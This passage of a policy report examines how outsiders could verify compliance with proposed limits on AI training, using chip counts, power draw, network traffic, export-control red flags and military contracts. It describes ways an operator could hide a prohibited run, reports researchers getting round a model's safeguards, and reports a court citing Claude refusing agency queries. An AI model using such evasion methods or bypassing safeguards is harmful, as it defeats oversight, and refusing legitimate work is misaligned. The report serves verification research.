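| 300 tokens a second per chip | 38,600 | 2.6 times too many |
| Chips do useful work half the time | 77,200 | 1.3 times too many |
| Peak demand is double the average | 154,300 | About 54,000 too few |

These assumptions are all plausible, and together they change the answer by a factor of 13. The uncertainty about a power reactor's fuel is much smaller. The same table could support an analyst's accusation that the company is hiding a training programme or the company's request to investors for money to buy more chips.

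Extreme cases would still stand out. If the company declared 100 billion tokens a day instead of 1 trillion, even the most favorable assumptions would justify only about 15,400 chips, and the site would be more than six times as large as needed. An analyst could also ask the company which models it runs, how fast they run and how demand varies over the day. The company might refuse for ordinary reasons, such as keeping competitors from learning how efficient its software is.

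A company could carry out a prohibited training run even at a site that matches its declared need. If it bought exactly enough chips for a peak of twice the average demand, half of them would be free when demand is average. That many chips need only hours to reach the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose, so the company could fit the run into its quiet periods.

### Why demand for AI computing has no ceiling

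The example also assumed that the chips' only legitimate use was serving customers. A company that serves models often trains them too, and training can use as many chips as the company allocates to it.

Research is another large use of computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, finds empirical support for the claim that AI companies are increasingly automating their own research and development, and cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation at 2028. Software that designs and runs experiments could use almost any number of chips, and the institute describes computing power at the leading companies as scarce. A nuclear reactor operator, by contrast, has no use for twice as much fuel.

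Companies also build before they have customers. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues gave, the 100,000 chips in the example would cost about $3.1 billion, and the 88,400 that look surplus in the first row of the table account for nearly $2.8 billion of that. In most industries, idle equipment worth that much would be hard to explain. An AI company, however, may be betting that demand will grow enough to use it, and some of those bets will fail and leave buildings half-empty without any prohibited purpose.

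Spare chips in a site's first year are weak evidence of prohibited intent. If most of them are still idle after three years, or running work the owner won't describe, a failed business plan becomes a less convincing explanation, because an owner with commercial motives would normally rent them out or sell them before newer chips made them obsolete.

Selling remote access to spare chips, a practice that the United States addressed in a new rule in November 2026, also complicates the test because the rented time counts as legitimate demand. A company's capacity may match its customers' needs perfectly while one of those customers is training something prohibited, possibly without the company's knowledge.

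Some proposed rules would make total capacity almost worthless as an indicator. The Institute for Progress suggests that if automated AI research reaches a dangerous threshold, governments should give companies incentives to move chips from that research to safety work or to serving customers. A company would own the same number of chips, in the same buildings, and draw much the same power whether it complied or cheated.

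### Counting chips instead of estimating need

Because the civilian need is so elastic, outsiders may do better to count the supply of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), from the Existential Risk Observatory, examines how far outsiders could do this. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip. The paper uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows the AI industry.

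Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for.

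That gives a rough upper bound on hidden clusters, since nobody can hide more chips than are missing. The bound is very loose, and its usefulness depends on the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed limits on training runs ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Breaking the lower limit would take 1,000 H100s, or 0.1% of the million missing chips, about twelve days at half speed. Breaking the higher limit would take 100,000 H100s nearly four months at the same speed. Chip accounting at its present accuracy can't rule out either violation, but the second would require a tenth of the missing chips to end up in one place.

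A chip's location and use can also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house roughly 3 million advanced AI chips, about 15% of the world's total, although it looked only for large sites.

A better use of the count is to compare one owner's purchases with the chips at its declared sites. Nuclear inspectors do something similar with uranium. Chips are in one way easier to account for, because they can be counted exactly, while uranium can be measured only to within a margin of error, as the discrepancy at the Iranian laboratory showed. Some discrepancies would be innocent, since chips break, sit in warehouses and change hands. But if an owner has bought 130,000 chips and declared 100,000, inspectors can ask where the other 30,000 are without having to estimate how fast a model runs.

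The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power much as they track bomb material. It suggests using intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain.

New chips would be easier to follow than chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at those few companies could follow each new chip to the site where it is installed. If that worked, outsiders would have to search for missing chips only once, when an agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for chips already sold to fail first as the limits get stricter.

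### How many ordinary sites draw the same power

Sometimes an outsider has no record of purchases and knows only how much electricity a building uses. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about one kilowatt for each H100, including its share of the rest of the server, so 10,000 chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW). Their paper gives a rough idea of how many other places use that much.

| H100 chips | Power | Data centres at least this large, worldwide | Other users with similar loads |
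|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large universities |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

The first and last counts come from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, and the middle one is only what must lie between them. They had 70% confidence in their range for the largest sites, but thought it was probably too low because their data missed some corporate data centres and some in China. The estimate is also three years old.

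Other industries also have sites with very large power capacity. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW. The biggest could draw 500 MW, as much power as 500,000 H100s.

Electricity use gives an analyst a list of candidates but little reason to suspect any one of them. If one of 1,000 data centres drawing more than 10 MW is doing prohibited work, knowing only that a particular data centre draws that much puts the odds that it is the one at 1 to 999. Other evidence would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to make the odds even.

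A constant load doesn't help much to identify a data centre either. Most commercial buildings use more power during the day than at night, while data centres run at nearly the same level around the clock, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and many factories.

### Mismatches that are still informative

Comparisons work better when both figures are physical. If a company declares 10,000 chips and its site draws 100 MW, the site is using about ten times the power that 10,000 H100s need. The company can't explain that difference with an argument about tokens. The building may contain other equipment, or chips that draw more power than H100s, but the company can show either to an inspector. This check tests only whether the declaration is accurate.

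Network traffic can be a more direct test of the declared purpose. During a large training run the chips exchange huge amounts of data, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that this traffic stays on the site's internal network. External traffic, such as downloads of training data and software or uploads of saved copies of the model, is modest and irregular. A site that serves customers exchanges data with the outside all day. If a site that is supposed to be serving the public has drawn 100 MW for six months but exchanged almost no data with the outside, its chips are probably doing something else.

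The number of separate connections and the range of places they come from would be more useful to analysts than the volume of traffic, because text takes up very little space. A token is about four characters of English, so 1 trillion tokens is about 4 terabytes. Spread over a day, that is less than half a gigabit a second, which a single fibre-optic link could easily carry. Images, video and the overhead of sending replies piece by piece would add to the volume, but it could still look small beside the site's power use.

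Looking for customers may be simpler, because an analyst can search for contracts, published prices and public complaints about outages without access to the building. Finding none after a year or two would be a stronger sign than any estimate of spare chips, because few companies could keep a real service of that size from public view.

An owner can weaken this evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a cheat could cut the training network off from the internet entirely, or send its traffic through ordinary channels. Cutting off the whole site would contradict a claim to be serving the public. A more effective method is to run a real business on a tenth of the chips and use the rest for something else. The traffic and customers would then be genuine, and the analyst would again have to estimate how many chips those customers need.

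Even a clear mismatch shows only that the declaration is wrong or incomplete. A company that trains a permitted model, or processes a large archive for its own use, would also have high power use and few outside connections. The next step is to ask for a corrected declaration. A company with an ordinary reason for the mismatch can usually supply one, which gives analysts new claims to check.

Inspectors would learn more from a device that could tell training AI models from serving them. The Institute for Progress describes meters, attached to a data centre's existing equipment, that would record limited data such as power draw and infer the type of work without sending sensitive information off the site. It considers this and other ways of verifying computing work immature, and says that by optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide are working on them.

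## Purchasing patterns, export-control red flags and catch-all clauses

Chip sellers often learn things about their buyers that satellites and power meters cannot detect. Carlson put illicit purchases third among his nine signs of weapons intent. Governments try to catch such purchases by making exporters responsible for noticing them. An exporter who sees something odd about an order must ask about it, and may be fined or imprisoned for shipping anyway.

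In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these duties under the Export Administration Regulations. *Part 732*, the BIS guide to using the regulations, lists five facts that determine what a seller must do: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. An engineer can establish what the item is, and the delivery address usually shows where it is going. For the other three, the seller has to rely on the buyer's honesty or on circumstantial evidence.

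### Red flags and "knowledge"

A red flag is a circumstance of a sale that requires the exporter to inquire before going ahead. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, and customers who offer cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance, turn down the usual installation and training, do not know how the product performs, or name a freight company as the final destination.

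An exporter who sees no red flags may generally rely on what the customer says about the end use. An exporter who does see one must ask about it and then reconsider all the information. If the answers explain the flag, the sale can go ahead. If they don't, the exporter should drop the sale or put the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application, and wait. Deliberately avoiding information is no defence. If managers tell sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use, BIS treats this as "self-blinding", which usually increases the penalty.

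The legal test is whether the exporter had "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user. American law defines knowledge of a circumstance to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", and officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts. The definition sets no numerical threshold, but a single red flag will rarely establish a high probability. The sign in the earlier worked example, which raised a suspicion from 5% to 14%, would justify asking the buyer a question but not making an accusation. The buyer's answer is often better evidence than the flag, because an honest buyer can normally produce a lease, a customer contract or an engineer on site, while a smuggler has to fake them.

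When officials alleged knowledge in a July 2025 case, they had several kinds of evidence. Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes chip-design software, agreed to a $140 million settlement over exports to China. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), an article on the university's compliance blog, summarises the case. In 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on its Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Cadence kept selling to a customer named CSCC, which BIS said was an alias for the university. CSCC's address closely matched one on the campus. Cadence's staff in China wrote to CSCC employees at university email addresses and installed hardware on university premises. Finance staff noticed that CSCC had no internet presence and no visible credit history.

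Officials combined what Cadence's sales, technical, finance and legal staff each knew. Nobody alleged that its one-person export compliance office knew all of it. Cadence had also asked CSCC for a letter of assurance in 2019, but was still penalized.

These facts were not equally strong evidence. Many honest small firms have no website, but installing equipment in the university's own buildings comes close to proving who the customer was. All the facts concerned the buyer's identity. Officials did not have to show what the university did with the software, because BIS had already made that judgement when it listed the university.

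### One sale, step by step

Suppose a cloud company in Portugal orders 1,000 H100 chips, worth about $31 million at the 2025 price, from an American server maker. The buyer registered in 2024, has a one-page website and gives a shared office as its address.

1. The seller classifies the item and checks the destination. The chips are on the American control list, but BIS does not require a licence for them merely because they are going to Portugal.
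2. The seller checks the Entity List and finds out who owns the buyer. If the ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, the sale needs a licence whatever the chips are for.
3. The seller notices the shared office and the thin website, which are both red flags, and has to inquire. It asks for a business licence, the address where the chips will run, and confirmation that the site has enough power and cooling.
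4. The seller weighs the answers. If a data centre near Porto confirms the contract and has two megawatts to spare, the flags have an explanation. If the data centre has never heard of the buyer, a seller who ships anyway risks a finding that it had "knowledge" of a diversion.

A catch-all clause requires a licence based on an item's suspected end use or end user, even if the item is on no control list. Suppose the same buyer also orders ordinary cooling pumps, which need no licence for Portugal, and a sales engineer then learns that the buyer will forward them to an intelligence unit of the Chinese army. Under BIS's military-intelligence clause, the seller now needs a licence for the pumps, because the clause covers any item subject to the regulations if the exporter has "knowledge" of such a use in China, Russia or certain other countries. Similar clauses cover nuclear, chemical and biological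 weapons and missiles. The clause for ordinary military uses is narrower, and for China it covers only a special list of items.

A Dutch seller of the pumps would follow a different procedure. Under the European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021, an unlisted item needs an authorisation if the national authority has told the exporter that the buyer may want it for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who becomes aware of such a purpose without being told must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. Member states may extend the duty to exporters who only have grounds for suspicion. The European exporter can therefore refer a doubtful case to an official, as an American exporter may also do, but an American exporter who doesn't must judge what it "knows" at its own risk.

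### The red flags for AI chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) added eleven red flags for AI chips. BIS listed only the flags. The ordinary explanations in the table are examples of what an honest buyer might say.

| What the seller notices | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | It entered the AI business later |
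| The customer received some before October 2022 and many more afterwards | Demand for AI grew |
| The address is a home, with no other site given, and the order is too big for personal use | The founder has not yet rented premises |
| The company has little or no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the original | It is new, or has a few large clients |
| The installation address or the parent's headquarters is unknown | The buyer is still choosing a site |
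| The recipient is a freight company, bank or other firm with no need for many chips | It is financing or forwarding the order |
| The address matches or resembles that of a blacklisted party | Both rent space in one building |
| The end user's address is a law firm, virtual office or shipping company | It registered there for tax reasons |
| The buyer is in a country that needs a licence | It has applied for one |
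| The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | Construction is behind schedule |
| A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users have no headquarters in China | It sells through resellers |

A buyer who appeared soon after the United States first restricted these chips in October 2022 might be a front for someone the rules had cut off. But ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a worldwide rush for chips, so most honest AI start-ups would raise this flag too, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

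The flag about power and cooling is much stronger because it rests on a physical limit. A buyer who wants 10,000 chips for a building that can supply one megawatt is either planning to build more capacity or sending the chips somewhere else, and a site visit can usually show which. BIS also tells sellers to look harder at any data centre that can run more than 10 megawatts of these servers. Hundreds of data centres are that large, so the threshold helps sellers decide which sites to check first but is not evidence of wrongdoing.

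Smugglers can also read the list of red flags. A decent website, a rented office and a fake lease cost little compared with $31 million of chips, so flags checked only on paper will mostly catch careless buyers. BIS recommends site visits or independent auditors, which are harder to deceive.

### Headquarters in place of purpose

On the same day in May 2025, BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applied the catch-all clauses to AI training. It covered the sale of chips to cloud providers that will train models for companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The seller may need a licence if it has "knowledge" that a model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025), a law firm's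 commentary, predicts that BIS will build cases on what a seller should have realised.

Such cases would be hard to prove because a chip seller is two steps away from the model's eventual use. It sells to a cloud provider, which trains the model for a customer that may not have decided what the model is for.

BIS has relied more on where a company is headquartered, a test that does not require inferring intent. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the National Law Review reports, BIS told exporters that they still need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, even if the company itself is in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. The requirement dates from November 2023, but some exporters had apparently assumed that it lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing a later rule. BIS let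 genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could generally still rent the same ones in another country. The American law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that selling computing time over a network was outside the regulations.

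BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, closes much of that gap. A seller now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries. Access through an intermediary counts. If a data centre takes on such a customer after buying its chips, the owner or operator needs a licence, and those already serving one have 90 days to get it. BIS will consider applications case by case. (The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, and does not mean the superhuman systems that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.)

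According to Wiley Rein's alert, the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Scher and colleagues propose a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the efficiency they assume, that many H100s would reach the limit in about fifteen days. The chips would draw less than one megawatt, far below the 10 megawatts at which BIS had earlier advised closer scrutiny.

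The headquarters test requires no evidence about what the customer does with the chips, so it covers a Chinese games studio as well as a Chinese missile laboratory. Other American lists, by contrast, name particular companies for their ties to China's armed forces. A Chinese parent company is weak evidence of military purpose, since most Chinese companies that rent computing power are presumably doing ordinary business. BIS defends the test on the grounds that computing power on this scale can train models that support weapons development, spying or cyber attacks. A seller can also apply the test by looking up a parent company, which is easier than inspecting a training run.

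BIS requires sellers, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate direct and indirect ownership, but a company can still hide its parent behind shell companies. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS (2025) suspended that change until 9 November 2026.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. BIS is in effect acting on a base rate, so an honest Malaysian buyer has to apply too.

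The remote-access requirement has one exception based on purpose. It does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos that a website shows each user. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security, but they run on the same kinds of chips as language models. A Chinese social media company could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and train something else on them at night, and the data centre would have to detect this from the workload or trust what the customer says.

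### Megaspeed

BIS can also restrict a buyer without establishing that it has broken any rule. On 23 November 2026 it announced that it was adding Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips to unauthorised users, but BIS did not state that any of them had diverted chips.

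American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law. The Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed but has brought no charges. Another listed firm, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed* reports that Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

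Trade records reviewed by Bloomberg suggest that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba. A huge order by a little-known firm with a big Chinese customer may look like smuggling to an analyst, but a company that only rented out equipment remotely would have left similar records, and such renting was generally legal until four days before the announcement. Investigators could learn more by comparing the serial numbers on Nvidia's invoices with the chips in Megaspeed's data centres.

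Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports former White House official Chris McGuire's view that the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's ability to get Nvidia's AI chips. He notes that BIS left out a designation that extends such bans to foreign-made goods, and that the chips come mostly from Taiwan. BIS says other rules already cover the chips. The listing still means that officials will by default deny any licence application from the seven companies, which is a serious penalty for a finding of risk.

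### Iraq's aluminium tubes

It may take years to establish what happened to Megaspeed's chips. In an earlier case, investigators eventually entered the country and found out what a suspicious purchase was for.

In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy up to 60,000 tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The tubes were 81 mm across and 900 mm long, with walls 3.3 mm thick. International control lists cover strong aluminium tubes of this width because they can be used as rotors, the spinning cylinders inside a gas centrifuge. Officials in Jordan seized a shipment that summer.

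The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, and most American agencies accepted this in a joint estimate in October 2002. The case rested partly on the specifications, since the alloy was strong and Iraq had demanded finer tolerances than a simple rocket seemed to need. Iraq would also pay as much as $17.50 a tube, which looked extravagant for a short-range rocket, and it had tried to hide the purchase by using intermediaries.

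The State Department's intelligence bureau and centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The specialists thought the tubes were too narrow, too long and too thick-walled to make good rotors. Iraq's earlier centrifuges had used wider rotors made of other materials. But the tubes were the right size for the body of an 81 mm artillery rocket that Iraq had copied from an Italian design, and Iraq had already used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions for those rockets.

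In March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of any use for the tubes except rockets. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, also judged that rockets were the best explanation, as the Energy Department's specialists had earlier. The group traced the fine tolerances to Iraqi engineers who were trying to make the rockets more accurate.

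The CIA overrated each sign because it thought mainly about how well the sign fitted a centrifuge programme. Secrecy is the clearest example, because UN sanctions also barred Iraq from buying the tubes for rockets. Iraq had reason to hide the purchase in either case, so the likelihood ratio for secrecy was close to 1. On the specifications, the CIA showed that Iraq could have machined the tubes into rotors. It paid too little attention to how unlikely a centrifuge designer was to order that size, which was exactly the size a rocket engineer would have ordered.

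Smuggled AI chips raise the same difficulty. Chinese companies need a licence for the most advanced American chips, so a games studio that cannot get a licence has much the same motive to smuggle them as an army laboratory. Proof of smuggling shows that someone broke export law, but it is only weak evidence of what the chips were for. Carlson's argument that an honest programme would not need illicit purchases is strongest where honest buyers can buy legally.

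### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used a catch-all clause without pointing to any suspicious buyer. It sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. The department has not published the letter, but the law firm Mayer Brown describes it on Mondaq.

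The department acted after an American company reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards, giving access to the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners, and access to Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

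The letter cited a statute on emerging technologies and the military-intelligence clause. The clause requires a licence if the exporter has "knowledge" of a military-intelligence use. It also lets BIS inform a company that particular exports need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to such a use. Officials can conclude that there is such a risk from the product alone. If a tool would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service and anyone can sign up for it, some service will probably get it.

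Suppose a model has a million foreign users and one in 100,000 works for a hostile intelligence service. The chance that at least one user does is above 99.99%, though the chance for any given user is 0.001%. The 99.99% figure could justify a restriction on the product. It does not help decide which users to investigate, because the model's abilities are the same whoever uses it.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities provided a factual basis for the finding of risk. It calls the letter's worldwide reach unprecedented, because the clause concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered every foreigner regardless of country or use. BIS had also said for years that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued, arguing that the department exceeded its powers.

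### Algorithms, data and models

Chip exporters ship a physical product to a delivery address. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined in 2026 how export controls apply to algorithms, training data and models, which usually move as files. Most of his criticism concerns control lists. These often cover software only if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, and technology only if it is "required" for the item's controlled performance. A basic machine-learning algorithm has so many uses that it will seldom meet either test, even when the finished model does.

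Catch-all clauses are meant to cover items missing from control lists. As Brockmann describes them, they apply to unlisted software and technology bound for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. But they depend on someone learning about the end use. Customs officers do not see file transfers, so authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics to detect violations. Some researchers may also not realise that they are exporters.

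Openly published models are a larger gap. Controls generally exempt information and software in the public domain, and SIPRI notes that many AI models are open source. The red-flag procedure also doesn't work when someone posts a model for anyone to download, because there is no customer to question.

There is also no agreement on which uses should count. Treaties give officials clear grounds for refusing exports that would help build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Brockmann finds no comparable standard for conventional military AI, such as software that selects targets. An exporter may therefore know what a foreign army plans to do with a model and still not know whether the export needs a licence.

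He suggests that governments specify which uses should trigger controls, possibly including fully autonomous weapons, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users. This would clarify what exporters should ask about. It would help less with general-purpose models, which a buyer can get for an office assistant and later adapt for a weapon without going back to the seller.

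## Military funding, staff and contracts

An analyst who cannot see what a facility produces may still learn that an army funds, runs or guards it. Carlson lists military involvement in a "civil" programme as the ninth of his signs of weapons intent. This sign is sound for nuclear work, because armies have few lawful reasons to take part in it. But armies have many lawful uses for AI, and they buy it from companies that also serve the public.

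### How armies prepare for nuclear weapons

Dalton and colleagues include a group of signs in their nuclear firewall that they call militarisation, meaning the steps that bring nuclear weapons into service with the armed forces. Dalton and colleagues withheld some details, but their published list includes:

- officers, or managers with military backgrounds, who administer the nuclear programme;
- military responsibility for building nuclear facilities and test sites;
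- military responsibility for their security and safety;
- training and equipment for storing and maintaining nuclear weapons;
- special missile or bomber units with their own bases;
- war plans that contain routes, target information and authorisation codes.

These signs are informative because an army needs trained crews, secure storage and a chain of command before it can rely on a warhead, and all of these take years to build. In several of the historical cases that the Carnegie team reviewed, preparations began years before the country had a bomb, so outsiders could have had an early warning. Such preparations also suggest that a government has decided to build a weapon and has a timetable, since one that only wants to keep the option open has little reason to train crews.

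Some signs are easier to spot because they disturb a routine. For example, a missile unit that gets unusual communications, guards and orders stands out from the others.

Some items on the list are much stronger evidence than others. An army's engineers may build a reactor because they are the best builders in the country, and any government will want armed guards around bomb-grade material. Authorisation codes for nuclear strikes are much harder to explain innocently. Dalton and colleagues concede that single signs of militarisation are hard to detect and somewhat ambiguous. They give such signs most weight when several appear together, alongside suspicious technical work.

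A government can also claim a military purpose that the treaty allows, such as reactors for submarines. Dalton and colleagues would give such claims the closest scrutiny, since naval reactors can run on low-enriched fuel. By contrast, they consider it reassuring when commercial companies run all of a country's fuel production.

An AI developer's commercial ownership is little evidence that its work has no military purpose. In the doctoral thesis *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) points out that governments paid for most earlier military technologies, whereas companies fund and lead most AI development for civilian customers. Armies that want good AI usually have to buy it from these companies. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they saw the US Defense Department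 as an attractive customer despite the many obstacles in its contracting rules.

### The Pentagon's contracts with AI developers

In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had received its award a month before the others. Breaking Defense (2025), a trade news site, reported that the companies would get the full amounts only if the office exercised all its contract options.

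The office wanted "agentic AI workflows", meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It planned to use AI in warfighting, intelligence and business systems. A contract on those terms could pay for a tool that helps choose targets or one that processes travel expenses, and an outsider could not tell which from the announcement.

The sums are also small compared with the cost of the hardware. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, $200 million would buy roughly 6,400 H100s, so a developer that owns 100,000 of them built most of its capacity for someone other than the military.

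A Chinese analyst who treated a defence contract as a sign of prohibited work would have flagged all four American developers in July 2025, without learning which of them, if any, was doing something that an agreement might forbid. American analysts looking at China have the same problem. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2021 that the Chinese military was investing about as much in AI as the American military.

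### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract, one of the four, ended in a public dispute. In February 2026 the company refused a demand from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to drop its limits on using Claude in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which ended its military contracts and stopped other defence contractors from using its technology. By then the armed forces were running Claude on classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a Romanian newspaper article relaying reports from Al Jazeera and Reuters, adds that they reportedly used it in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

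Outsiders learned more from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic than from the contract, which showed only that the Pentagon was a customer. They learned which uses Anthropic would not accept, and that it would keep to those limits despite losing business it values at billions of dollars. A usage policy alone is weak evidence because any company can publish one for free. Keeping to the policy after losing the customer is stronger evidence, although it is little evidence of how the armed forces had used Claude before.

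Two courts then judged the same facts under different statutes, both of which Hegseth had relied on. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) compares the two. The narrower statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a national security system. The broader one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person".

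In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the narrower law. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the broader law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the majority accepted evidence of two problems: Claude had turned down queries from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that the model might fail during an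 operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges relied on Anthropic's ability, in theory, to influence the model through training and updates.

The majority did not find that Anthropic intended harm, and held that the law required no such finding. The dissenting judge thought the law did require one. So the government lost where it had to show a hostile motive and won where it had to show only that the company could cause trouble. The second kind of rule is much easier to apply using circumstantial evidence, but a finding under it is little evidence of what the company intended.

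Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In Lawfare, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

### How military-civil fusion works

China's official policy of military-civil fusion calls for the civilian economy and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to share technology, staff and resources. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study, traces the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to help the economy by also producing civilian goods. Fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007, is also meant to bring civilian technology into the armed forces.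 Xi Jinping has since made it a central part of his defence policy.

The government pursues this in two main ways. It encourages companies and universities to cooperate with the PLA and the state arms makers, so that technology can pass between them. It has also changed its buying rules to let more private firms compete for military contracts, partly to put pressure on an inefficient state sector. For a small company, a first contract may lead to subsidies, a better reputation and invitations to bid for unadvertised work.

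The drone maker Sichuan Tengden is an example of what the policy is supposed to achieve. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, who had helped design two fighter jets, founded the company in 2016, and two regional governments invested in it. It later sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, which has flown it on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system.

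The founder's career is the sort of staff tie that analysts look for, but it would have been weak evidence alone, since drone companies everywhere want aircraft engineers. The investments were weak evidence too, because Chinese regional governments back many kinds of business. But the sale of an armed drone to a military unit leaves little doubt that part of the company's work is military.

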